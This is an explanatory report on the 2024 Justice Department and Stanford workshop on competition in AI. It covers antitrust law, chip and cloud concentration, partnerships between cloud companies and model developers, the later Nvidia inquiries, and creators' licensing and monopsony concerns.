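# The 2024 Justice Department and Stanford Workshop on Promoting Competition in AI

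## What was the workshop, and what did the Justice Department say there?

On May 30, 2024, the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice held a one-day public workshop at Stanford University on competition in the AI industry. The Stanford Graduate School of Business and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) co-hosted it. The department's announcement, *Justice Department and Stanford University to Cohost Workshop*, gave the scope as everything "from the chip to the app". Jonathan Kanter, the Assistant Attorney General who then led the Division, said in the announcement that he wanted to hear about the bottlenecks facing new and established firms, and about AI's effect on authors, musicians and artists.

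Anyone could watch the workshop on a livestream from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who was then the Division's chief economist, oversaw the programme, according to SIEPR's *All eyes on AI*. The table follows the agenda in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject, in order | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Opening remarks | Jonathan Kanter, Antitrust Division |
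| The EU AI Act | Věra Jourová, European Commission |
| AI infrastructure and foundation models | Percy Liang, Stanford |
| Applications | Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI |
| Health care | Ben Handel and Ziad Obermeyer, UC Berkeley; Elena Viboch, General Catalyst; Allison Oelschlaeger, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services; David Kizner, Viz.ai |
| Chips and hardware | Victor Peng, AMD; Chris Wolf, VMware by Broadcom; Mazhar Memon, OSCI Labs; Alex Gaynor, Federal Trade Commission; Blanche Savary de Beauregard, Mistral AI |
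| Recorded remarks | Senator Amy Klobuchar |
| Competition in foundation models | Karen Croxson, UK Competition and Markets Authority; Jayesh Govindarajan, Salesforce; Venky Ganesan, Menlo Ventures; David George, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Keynote | Condoleezza Rice, Hoover Institution |
| Creators' rights | Kathi Vidal, US Patent and Trademark Office; Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA (the performers' union); David Lowery, University of Georgia; Michael Fricklas, Advance Publications; Jonathan Taplin, University of Southern California |
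| Regulation | Elham Tabassi, National Institute of Standards and Technology; Atur Desai, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Shankar Ponnekanti, TrustLab; Ellen Goodman, Rutgers University |

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had no panelists at the workshop. The companies whose power most worried the speakers were among those absent, so they could not respond. AMD, Mistral and venture capital investors did have panelists, and two other large companies, Salesforce and Broadcom, also sent people. Much of what the audience heard about the dominant chip maker and the big cloud companies came from competitors, customers, investors and regulators, so it may have been one-sided.

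The workshop had no legal force. The Antitrust Division collected opinions at Stanford, but it made no rules and did not find that anyone had broken the law. To stop conduct it thinks is illegal, the Division has to win a case in court or reach a settlement.

### The law the Division enforces

Congress wrote the antitrust laws in general terms and left the courts to decide, case by case, which conduct breaks them, as the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which shares the job of enforcement with the Division) explains in its overview. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) sets out the provisions that matter most here:

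- **Sherman Act, section 1 (1890)** covers agreements. It prohibits those that restrain trade unreasonably. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal automatically. Courts judge most other agreements, exclusive contracts among them, by asking how much market power the defendant has and what the agreement does to competition.
- **Sherman Act, section 2** covers what a company does alone. Having a monopoly is legal. The offence requires monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60% and substantial barriers to entry, together with conduct that excludes rivals by some means other than a better product or business skill.
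- **Clayton Act, section 7 (1914)** covers mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The numerical test for mergers between competitors uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If four firms have 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 2,800. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, though the companies can rebut the presumption. If the smallest firm in the example merged with one of the others, the index would rise by 600.

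The legal standards for a merger between a supplier and its customer are less definite, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as not firmly settled. This matters for AI because many of the concerns raised at the Stanford workshop were about relationships between suppliers and customers.

### The AI stack

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain (Google's AI research team) and the education company Coursera, described the AI industry as a "stack" of layers, according to the Justice Department's summary report, *Promoting Competition in AI*. Semiconductors are at the base. Cloud computing services are the next layer up, and they rent out the computing power that AI needs. Next come foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Applications are at the top, and their revenue pays for the layers below.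 Ng also mentioned an "orchestration layer" of software for building systems on top of language models. He thought this layer was competitive for now, but he suspected that several startups were trying to dominate it.

Each layer depends on the one below for something it cannot easily do without, so market power at one layer can hurt companies at another. Suppose a cloud company develops models and also sells compute to rival developers. It has both the means and a motive to charge them more or turn them away, which antitrust lawyers call foreclosure. It may also see confidential information about its rivals' plans. But a company that makes its own inputs avoids paying another firm's markup, and its customers may get lower prices. This is why courts do not treat vertical integration, where one company operates at several layers, as harmful in itself.

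Senator Klobuchar suggested that cloud providers might favour their own AI models over those of other developers, according to *Highlights from the DOJ's recent competition & AI workshop*, an account of the day by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Kanter's opening remarks

Kanter's speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, begins with three earlier antitrust cases. The government's case against Standard Oil split the oil trust into 34 companies, whose descendants include ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Marathon. The break-up of the Bell telephone system, in his account, brought competition to telephone markets and made room for the American telecom and internet industries. He said the Division's 2001 win against Microsoft "opened up the modern digital economy". He concluded from these cases that enforcement at moments of industrial change leads to innovation.

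Kanter's argument moves from correlation to causation. He first said that effective enforcement "often coincides with" major technological change, and a few sentences later that it "spurs innovation in its wake". New companies and products did follow all three cases, but scholars dispute how much the cases contributed, and there are other explanations. Standard Oil was losing market share before 1911 as new oil fields opened in Texas. Regulators had let competitors into parts of AT&T's business before the break-up, and the internet grew out of a network the Defense Department funded. Google was founded in 1998, three years before the Microsoft ruling. Kanter's defenders can reply that Microsoft held back from crushing companies like Google because a court was watching, which is plausible but very hard to test.

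The Microsoft case also had a more mixed result than the speech suggests. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems. It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market and sent a claim about bundling the browser with Windows back to the trial court. It also threw out the order to break up the company, and Microsoft stayed whole. The earlier break-ups did not all last either. ExxonMobil is a merger of two Standard Oil descendants, and today's AT&T is a regional Bell company that bought its former parent in 2005.

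Kanter picked cases the government won. He left out IBM, which the Division sued in 1969. The Division dropped that suit in 1982, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, and the personal computer industry flourished anyway.

Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft were all long-established by the time they lost, so their cases are better evidence for suing an entrenched monopolist than for intervening early in a young market, which is what critics oppose. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, criticises regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain for opening investigations and considering other preemptive action in AI before anyone can identify significant harm to competition. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, likewise finds nothing in the industry's structure, conduct or performance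 that justifies hasty enforcement.

It is less clear how much this counts against Kanter. In the speech he promised to study the industry and enforce the existing statutes, and he asked for no special power to act early. ITIF also wants the antitrust laws to be ready to police AI, as they policed earlier industrial changes. They seem to disagree mostly about when an investigation is premature, which three old court cases cannot settle.

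Kanter's successor, Gail Slater, made the same argument with a newer example. In *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks*, she cited the Division's case against Google over online search, in which the judge ordered Google to share important data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. She said the order was already laying the foundation for a more competitive AI industry, but she was speaking in September 2025, within weeks of the ruling, so this was a prediction.

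Kanter then turned from history to his concerns about AI. He said that building it takes huge amounts of data and computing power, which gives companies that are already dominant a head start. Network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, could help those companies control the new markets. Firms with power in the existing digital economy also have a strong incentive to control whatever might replace it. He named no AI company and gave no figures.

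Kanter's point about compute is the easiest to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate of around $390 million for training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, excluding data and salaries. Few companies can spend that much. But the report also cites DeepSeek's claim to have trained one of its models in about 57 days on 2,048 chips, and says that large investments by several companies may suggest a market that is competitive for now, if small. Kanter was right that the cost of entry is high, but the speech did not address whether it is high enough to protect the incumbents.

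Kanter spent more of the speech on his warning about creators than on data, compute and network effects together. Generative AI draws on human writing, art and ideas, and he feared that without competition for those works, AI companies could use their power as buyers to avoid paying for them. He extended the point to journalists, and to the physicians and patients whose health data goes into AI models.

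Kanter's last topic was the law. He said the antitrust statutes adapt, and that their principles apply to machine learning as they did to steam and transistors. He said that monopolising a market for creative works is still monopolisation when a language model is involved, and that rivals who combine to set prices are still colluding when an algorithm helps them. On the second point, he cited a brief that the Division and the FTC had filed two months earlier in a private lawsuit over hotel room prices.

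A brief like that gives the government's view of the law, which the court can reject. But the Division did act on the theory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Accomplishments* (2025) lists filings on algorithmic collusion in several private cases, the Division's own suit against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, and a settlement with the landlord Cortland.

Kanter promised that the Division would "have something to say" about violations, but as of November 13, 2026, neither the Division nor the FTC had sued any company for anticompetitive conduct related to generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, who took over as acting head after Slater left, said in April 2026 that his team monitors the AI industry. He declined to comment specifically on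 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Cooperation between competitors is subject to section 1 of the Sherman Act, whatever the motive.

### The record of the day

The Division published Kanter's speech as prepared, but he did not stick to the text. SIEPR quotes him on the "seriousness and urgency" of getting people who rarely meet into one room, a line missing from the prepared version. The recording, which the organisers promised to post on Stanford's event page, is the source for his exact words.

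The public could send written comments until July 15, 2024, and some made arguments that the absent companies might have made. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, called the AI market young, dynamic and competitive in *Comments to DOJ on Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence*, and argued that partnerships between large firms and startups often help competition. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, warned that overly strict regulation creates its own barriers. MLex's *Antitrust overenforcement in AI markets against Big Tech* (2024) summarises the comment from the International Center for Law & Economics, which went further and argued that too much enforcement could cause the harms that policymakers want to prevent. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, instead called for strong enforcement.

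The summary report came later. It is undated, but it refers to Athey as the "then-Chief Economist", which suggests that the Division finished it after she had left the post. The Department's event page, last updated on April 24, 2025, links to the report. The Division states in the introduction that the speakers' views "do not necessarily represent the views of the Antitrust Division", so a remark in the report is evidence of what a speaker thought, not of what the Division would argue in court.

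The summary report groups the sessions by subject and ends most of them with questions for further study, but it does not summarise Kanter's speech or include Klobuchar's point about cloud providers favouring their own models. In places it attributes a view only to "one panelist" or "the panelists", so readers can't tell whether the speaker came from a regulator, a startup or a company that sells chips.

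## Who controls the chips, the cloud and the money that AI companies need?

A company that wants to train a large AI model needs specialised chips, a data centre to run them in, and investors to pay for both. In May 2024 Nvidia dominated the market for these chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold most of the world's cloud computing, and they were investing billions of dollars in model developers that were also their customers.

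### Chips

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary report, Victor Peng, then president of the chip company AMD, explained why AI runs on graphics chips. He called the central processing unit (CPU) in an ordinary computer a "jack of all trades" that works through tasks in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many small calculations at once. GPUs suit video games because they can work out the colour of one pixel without waiting for the others.

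AI models need the same kind of calculation, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids produces a million new entries, each of which takes a thousand multiplications. No new entry depends on any other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at the same time.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs improve. Developers split this work across a huge number of chips, which have to keep exchanging results and so need to be in one place with fast connections. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights and takes far less hardware per request. Chris Wolf of Broadcom said one of his company's applications answered a large volume of queries with only four GPUs.

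Blanche Savary de Beauregard was general counsel of Mistral, a French model developer about a year old with 55 employees. Her panel heard that the most powerful chips were scarce and that companies able to assemble them into an efficient training system were "even more rare", which she called a "massive bottleneck". Customers who wanted to run a developer's model on their own premises also had to queue for chips.

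She said that a startup without cash cannot get the chips it needs to train a model, and that it then struggles to persuade investors it is a "realistic actor for the future". Google or Microsoft can avoid this problem by paying for chips with profits from search or software.

Peng did not dispute her account, but told her that a competing chip was "coming to your rescue". AMD had launched that chip about six months earlier, so he had a commercial reason to say the shortage would pass. He also wanted the government to "wait and see" and step in only if competition became less fair.

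So far he looks about half right. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Reuters, reports that AMD has since signed multibillion-dollar deals with AI labs and cloud companies, and that Broadcom is developing specialised processors with Google. It also describes Nvidia as still dominant. Nvidia reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026, up 73% in a year. Its revenue for the full year, covered in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), was more than three times what it had been two years before. These figures don't measure market share, and a fast-growing market has room for several sellers, but AMD's chips clearly did not stop Nvidia's growth.

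A rival chip may not be enough to challenge Nvidia, partly because developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving them to another company's chips takes work. Peng warned at the workshop that there would be less innovation if one company closed off everything from the chips to the software, and he said this was partly why AMD made much of its software open source. Open software also benefits AMD as a challenger because it makes it easier for customers to switch.

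Mazhar Memon of OSCI Labs gave the example of a health startup that has to comply with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. If only one cloud provider offers the AI capability it needs in a compliant form, and the startup cannot get that provider's GPUs, it has no alternative. The summary report states as fact that there is only one such provider. That is hard to accept for cloud computing in general, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer HIPAA-compliant services, but Memon may have meant a particular AI service.

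### Cloud companies and their partners

Karen Croxson of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out three risks:

- Firms that control critical inputs, such as chips, could restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
- Firms that are already powerful in the markets where people use AI could distort customers' choices there.
- Partnerships and investments could let firms with power at both levels hold back competition.

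Croxson's team had found over 90 linked investments involving the biggest technology firms. That number is a poor measure of control, because an investment can be anything from a tiny shareholding to a deal that determines where a startup buys its computing. She said these arrangements can be "complex and opaque", and that regulators should monitor them and judge each on its merits.

Jayesh Govindarajan of Salesforce worried about exclusive deals between the largest cloud companies and model developers. He described foundation models as building blocks that other companies use to make whole products. If each leading model is available on only one cloud, the industry could split into separate vertical stacks. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought the cloud companies were trying to "commoditize" models, or make them cheap and interchangeable, so that the profit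 goes to the companies that rent out the computers.

A cloud company with exclusive rights to the best model wants customers to think that model is special, while one without such rights gains if customers think any model will do. Both men could be right, but about different companies. Both also had a business interest in the question, since Salesforce competes with Microsoft in business software and Andreessen Horowitz invests in model developers.

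An invented example shows how an exclusive deal could shut out a rival. Suppose a cloud company called Northern has 60 business customers and fixed costs of $600 million a year, or $10 million per customer. Its larger competitor, Southern, gets exclusive rights to the best AI model. Half of Northern's customers need that model, and because splitting their data between two clouds is awkward, they move everything to Southern. Northern now has to recover $20 million a year from each of its 30 remaining customers. If it raises prices, more will leave. A new model developer that hoped to rent chips from Northern may no longer be able to afford to expand.

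This only works if the exclusive model is much better than the alternatives. If Northern can offer a model nearly as good, most of its customers will stay. A court would look at how good the alternatives are and how much of the market the deal ties up.

Savary de Beauregard replied that startups working at one layer of the stack need these partnerships. Her company, Mistral, had no cloud business, so it had to work with hyperscalers both to get compute and to reach customers. She was uneasy that European authorities and the FTC were studying such deals, because their actions could end up reducing competition. Mistral had a partnership with Microsoft to protect, but her argument does not depend on that. If regulators scared off large investors, an independent developer could be left without compute.

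### The replies from industry groups and think tanks

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Its comment to the Division cited a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. The report counted more than 250 foundation models from 94 companies since 2018, 57% of them with open licences, and 13 AI startups worth at least $1 billion as of May 2023. CCIA concluded from this variety and from falling development costs that scarce hardware was not creating significant barriers to entry.

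The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. A count gives a small research model the same weight as GPT-4, and 94 developers can all depend on one chip supplier. The open licences are better evidence, because a company that can adapt someone else's model does not have to train its own. That helps businesses that build applications, but not a startup like Mistral that wants to train frontier models.

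ITIF's *Comments to the US Department of Justice Antitrust Division* (2024) likewise denied that compute had proven to be an entry barrier. ITIF pointed out that many companies sell cloud computing, and that Anthropic had trained its Claude models on the cloud of its rival Google. It said Nvidia faced "meaningful potential competition" from AMD and Intel, and had overtaken Intel and Qualcomm. ITIF also argued that a company selling a whole stack has a strong incentive to keep every part working well.

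Later evidence on compute goes against ITIF and CCIA. New companies have entered the market, but the estimated cost of training Grok 4 suggests that entry takes a lot of money, as Savary de Beauregard said. DeepSeek's cheaper training makes the barrier look lower, though even DeepSeek used more chips than most startups could get.

ITIF's argument about partnerships held up better. Its main example was Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which had not stopped Anthropic from offering its models on Google's cloud, or Amazon from selling access to models by Meta, Mistral and others. Since then, Anthropic has also begun scaling Claude on Microsoft's Azure, using Nvidia systems, and Nvidia has announced an investment in Anthropic. Anthropic has therefore dealt with all three of the largest cloud companies, which doesn't fit well with a future in which each company's chips, cloud and models are closed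 to rivals.

OpenAI's history is more mixed. Microsoft was once its exclusive cloud provider, but in November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. However, under an agreement announced that October, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to host the programming interface that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, which is close to what Govindarajan feared.

*Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024) gave the most detailed defence of partnerships. ICLE, a research centre that is sceptical of much antitrust enforcement, argued that the recent deals gave the big firms no control. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then worth $18.4 billion, without getting any board seats. Microsoft's $16 million stake in Mistral was less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had also hired two of Inflection AI's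 three founders and paid $620 million for non-exclusive rights to sell access to Inflection's model. ICLE saw no evidence yet that this gave Microsoft influence over Inflection's strategy.

ICLE's larger point was that overenforcement against the big technology companies could protect OpenAI, which was well ahead of everyone else in 2024. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. Manne and colleagues argued that the strongest challenge to OpenAI might come from the big technology companies, either directly or through the startups they funded. They added that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all developing chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

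This prediction has held up. By late 2025 Google's Gemini models were competing with OpenAI's best. But Google's progress counts against another ICLE suggestion, that small companies might have an edge over established platforms in AI. Google caught up with the help of its own chips, data centres and cash, the advantages Kanter had warned about.

ICLE's argument about control has held up less well. The FTC ordered companies to provide documents for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to revenue, consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that the deals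 could make it harder for developers to switch and could give cloud companies sensitive information about them. Contracts like these can give a shareholder with a small stake a lot of influence. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

The CMA reviewed five deals and stopped none of them: the three in the FTC study and Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection. Four did not qualify for a full merger investigation under British rules, which fits ICLE's view that the deals did not need one. In the fifth, the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger, but cleared it as harmless. Manne and colleagues had written that hiring founders did not fall under merger law.

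### How the agencies divided the work

In June 2024, about a week after the workshop, the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department and the FTC had agreed that the Justice Department would take the lead in investigating Nvidia, and the FTC in investigating Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies had been negotiating for months, so the workshop probably didn't prompt the agreement. Politico had described their talks over OpenAI and Microsoft in January.

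In an interview with the *Financial Times* that same week, Kanter said he was looking at "monopoly choke points" in AI, including computing power, training data, cloud services, engineering talent and chips. He wanted to know how chipmakers decide who gets their most advanced products. He also said that sometimes the most meaningful intervention is in real time, because it can be less invasive. These remarks went further than his Stanford speech and were much closer to the early action that Barnett and ITIF oppose.

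On July 23 the Justice Department, the FTC, the CMA and the European Commission issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. The three main risks they listed were nearly the same as Croxson's: concentrated control of key inputs, powerful firms extending their position into AI, and partnerships that make both problems worse. The CMA had published its version in April, so the ideas predated the workshop. The four agencies also agreed on three principles (fair dealing, interoperability and choice), but the statement created no new rules, and each agency continued to make its own decisions under its own laws.

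### Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that investigators are looking at the company's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and at whether it pressed customers to buy. According to 鲍, officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, the shortage Savary de Beauregard described would have given Nvidia a way to win sales in other markets.

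Groq designs chips for inference. According to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs*, Nvidia dominates training but has faced much more competition in inference, from AMD and from startups such as Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, its president and other engineers, but did not buy the company.

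The deal's price is in dispute. CNBC reported $20 billion, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal used that figure in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia. But The Energy Mag cites Nvidia's annual filing, which gives $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. The filing is the better source for what Nvidia paid, because a public company can be held legally liable for misstating such figures. One guess is that the $3 billion difference might be pay for the staff who moved.

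Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that Nvidia's deal with Groq "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating the same question and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Companies have to report large mergers to the government and wait before completing them, but a non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring do not normally trigger that duty.

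Nvidia argues that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Stanciuc points out that both can be true of a company that can no longer compete as it did. The government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger. The CMA's Inflection decision shows that a regulator can reach that view, but the CMA was applying British law.

Even if the Justice Department wins, the penalty may be small. Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the Groq deal. In 2025 the maximum fine for completing a merger without reporting it was $53,088 a day. A full year of fines would come to about $19 million, and Nvidia agreed to pay nearly 900 times that for the deal.

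The government has more leverage over Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models and data, because the deal has not closed. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, Stan reports. Nvidia could, for example, make Hugging Face's software work first and best on its own chips, which would make AMD's chips harder to sell. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds.

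Both inquiries appeared to be open as of late October 2026. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

It is less clear who will decide. *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026) reported in June that Omeed Assefi planned to step down as acting head of the Antitrust Division. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward then took over direct oversight without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Trump's nominee for the permanent job is Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission. Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports that several Democrats challenged his independence at his Senate hearing in August. It is uncertain whether the Senate has since confirmed him.

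Woodward has openly supported involving political appointees in antitrust cases. In September he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. 鲍 found no sign that Trump himself had taken part in the Nvidia investigation. When Reuters asked about Hugging Face, the department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence".

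## Who gets access to data, and are the people behind it paid?

Developers also need data, and much of what they train models on is books, news articles, songs and pictures made by other people. By the time of the workshop, developers had collected most of this work from the web without paying for it.

### Kanter's monopsony argument

Monopsony is market power held by a buyer. If only one company wants to buy a work, its owner has to take that company's price or sell nothing, rather than wait for a better offer from another company. Kanter feared that AI companies could use this power "on levels we have never seen before", and asked what incentive future writers and artists would have to create. He said market power on the internet had already caused problems in journalism that could spread to other creative work.

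An invented example shows how this works. Ten works are each worth 10 to an AI developer. The first owner will sell for 1, the second for 2, and so on up to 10, so the number of works supplied equals the price offered. Developers who compete will outbid each other until the price reaches 10, and all ten works sell. A lone developer chooses the price that earns it the most:

| Price offered | Works supplied | Developer's profit |
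|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The developer pays 5 per work and gets five works. If it offered 6, it would gain 4 on a sixth work but pay 1 more for each of the other five, or 5 in total. The owners' total income falls from 100 to 25, and five works go unsold even though the developer values them at least as much as their owners do.

The real market is different in several ways. There were several large developers in 2024, so the concern was that a single buyer could emerge later. An owner can license the same work to many developers at once. Most of the works already exist, so the harm from low pay would come later, when people make fewer new books and songs.

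Copyright law is a bigger problem for the argument. US law permits some uses of protected works, called fair use, without permission or payment. If training is fair use, a developer that has a copy of a book can train on it without paying for a licence, and more competition between developers won't get the author paid. Kanter partly recognised this when he said that creators' incentives would depend on competition "acting in concert with the IP system", but the Antitrust Division does not decide what copyright covers.

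Fair use excuses copying but doesn't oblige anyone to hand over a copy, so the owner of a private archive can still charge for access.

### The creators' panel

The four panelists on creators' rights had all worked for decades in music, media or entertainment, and none was an AI developer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, all four were worried about AI being trained on creators' work without payment.

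Michael Fricklas was the chief legal officer of Advance Publications, which owns the magazine publisher Condé Nast. He argued that paying for training data creates competition, because creators will compete to have their work included. If the work is free, "everybody has all of it and that form of competition disappears". He compared unpaid training to clear-cutting a forest for wood. The comparison suits journalism best, because a model can't answer questions about today's news without new reporting, which is expensive.

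David Lowery, a musician who teaches at the University of Georgia, complained that companies were selling to musicians' customers "music that's derived from their own music at a cheaper rate". By contrast, a bar that licenses one of his songs doesn't use it to make a competing song. Jonathan Taplin similarly said that AI clones take revenue from the original artists.

This harm differs from monopsony. Lowery was objecting to competition from a cheaper rival, which antitrust law usually encourages. His complaint is much stronger if the rival used his work illegally, and whether it did is again a question of copyright.

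Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA described contracts that companies had already signed. In less than a year, the union had won detailed rules on digital replicas of actors, including their voices. It had made less progress on limiting AI training because, he said, "almost every company is scared to limit themselves on the input side" while the courts were still considering fair use. Actors also have leverage over studios, which need them to turn up for work, whereas a developer that already has the film does not need them.

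Speaking about replicas, he said it "is not OK to take someone's face, voice, performance" and use them without permission, according to Courthouse News' *Feds see 'narrow window' to regulate AI as Silicon Valley innovation explodes*.

Speaking before the panel, Kathi Vidal, who then ran the US Patent and Trademark Office, said that new companies need intellectual property to raise money and compete. She said the government was looking for a balance that would protect industries such as literature and music while allowing innovation based on "the ingestion of data", but she did not say what that balance would be. In his own session, Andrew Ng offered some opposition to the creators' view, stressing access to data and fair use as ways to avoid bottlenecks.

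### Selling rights together

One songwriter's catalogue is worth very little to a model trained on billions of items, and negotiating a separate licence for it could cost more than the licence itself. Collective licensing avoids separate negotiations by letting many rights holders license their works through one organisation. Fricklas favoured private schemes, which would let small newspapers sell their rights in one place. He thought there might soon be tens of thousands of specialised models to license to, but Taplin doubted that many AI companies would be left to buy licences. Lowery preferred voluntary schemes to compulsory ones.

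Fricklas acknowledged that competition rules apply to these schemes. Sellers who agree on a price may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if each is small.

The leading case is *BMI v. CBS*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1979. BMI and a similar organisation, ASCAP, sold blanket licences that let a broadcaster play any song in their catalogues for one fee. The television network CBS called this price-fixing. The Court agreed that the composers had literally joined together to set a price, but held that the licence was not automatically illegal. It gave broadcasters immediate access to a huge catalogue, which no composer could offer alone, and saved thousands of separate negotiations. Composers could also still license their songs directly. The Court sent the case back for a fuller review of the effects on competition, and CBS eventually lost.

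An AI licensing group would therefore be legally safer if its members could still make their own deals and its licence offered buyers something individual licences could not. The ruling doesn't guarantee that such a group would be legal. BMI and ASCAP also operate under court orders that let a judge set their fees when they can't agree with a customer.

Joint pricing can sometimes correct a monopsony. In the example above, suppose the owners agree not to sell for less than 8. The lone developer still makes a profit of 2 on each work, so it buys eight instead of five. But if developers are already competing, the price is 10, and raising it would drive buyers away. US courts have been reluctant to let sellers decide that a buyer is too powerful. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia raised their fees.

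Unions have an exemption from antitrust law, which is why SAG-AFTRA can bargain over pay. Independent songwriters generally don't have one, and several groups asked for it. In *Comments of the Independent Music Creator Community regarding Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Songwriters Guild of America, the Society of Composers & Lyricists and Music Creators North America said three companies control about 70 to 80 percent of the world's recordings and compositions. With that much control in three companies, a developer can sign three deals and ignore everyone else. The Authors Guild later asked for an exemption so that writers could form licensing cooperatives.

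Independent musicians do face this problem, but they may not need an exemption to solve it. BMI and ASCAP have operated without one for decades. An exemption would most help a group that wanted to refuse a developer access until the developer agreed to its terms, but that kind of refusal also poses the greatest risk to competition.

### Can developers license everything?

CCIA, the tech trade group, told the Division that a licensing requirement would be "essentially impossible" because models need so much data, nobody has a complete record of who owns it, and copyright protects a work as soon as someone writes it down or records it, even without registration. CCIA also warned that developers might fall back on books more than a century old, and that their models would absorb the prejudices in those books.

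The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 publishers, wanted the government to encourage voluntary collective licensing. The Authors Guild lists deals with the Associated Press, News Corp, HarperCollins, Wiley and others, which show that AI companies can license large collections from known owners. CCIA seems right that a developer could not license everything on the web, where millions of people own posts and pages that they have never registered, but a developer could still pay for a newspaper archive.

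Derek Slater, a technology policy consultant who used to work at Google, argued in *Comment in re: DoJ and Stanford Workshop* (2024) that licences might also protect the largest AI companies from competition. Google has scanned 40 million books at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and few others could repeat that. New barriers to collecting data would help companies that already have it, as well as large media companies, which are better placed than individual artists to sell licences. Slater added that the workshop had ignored artists who use AI tools in their own work.

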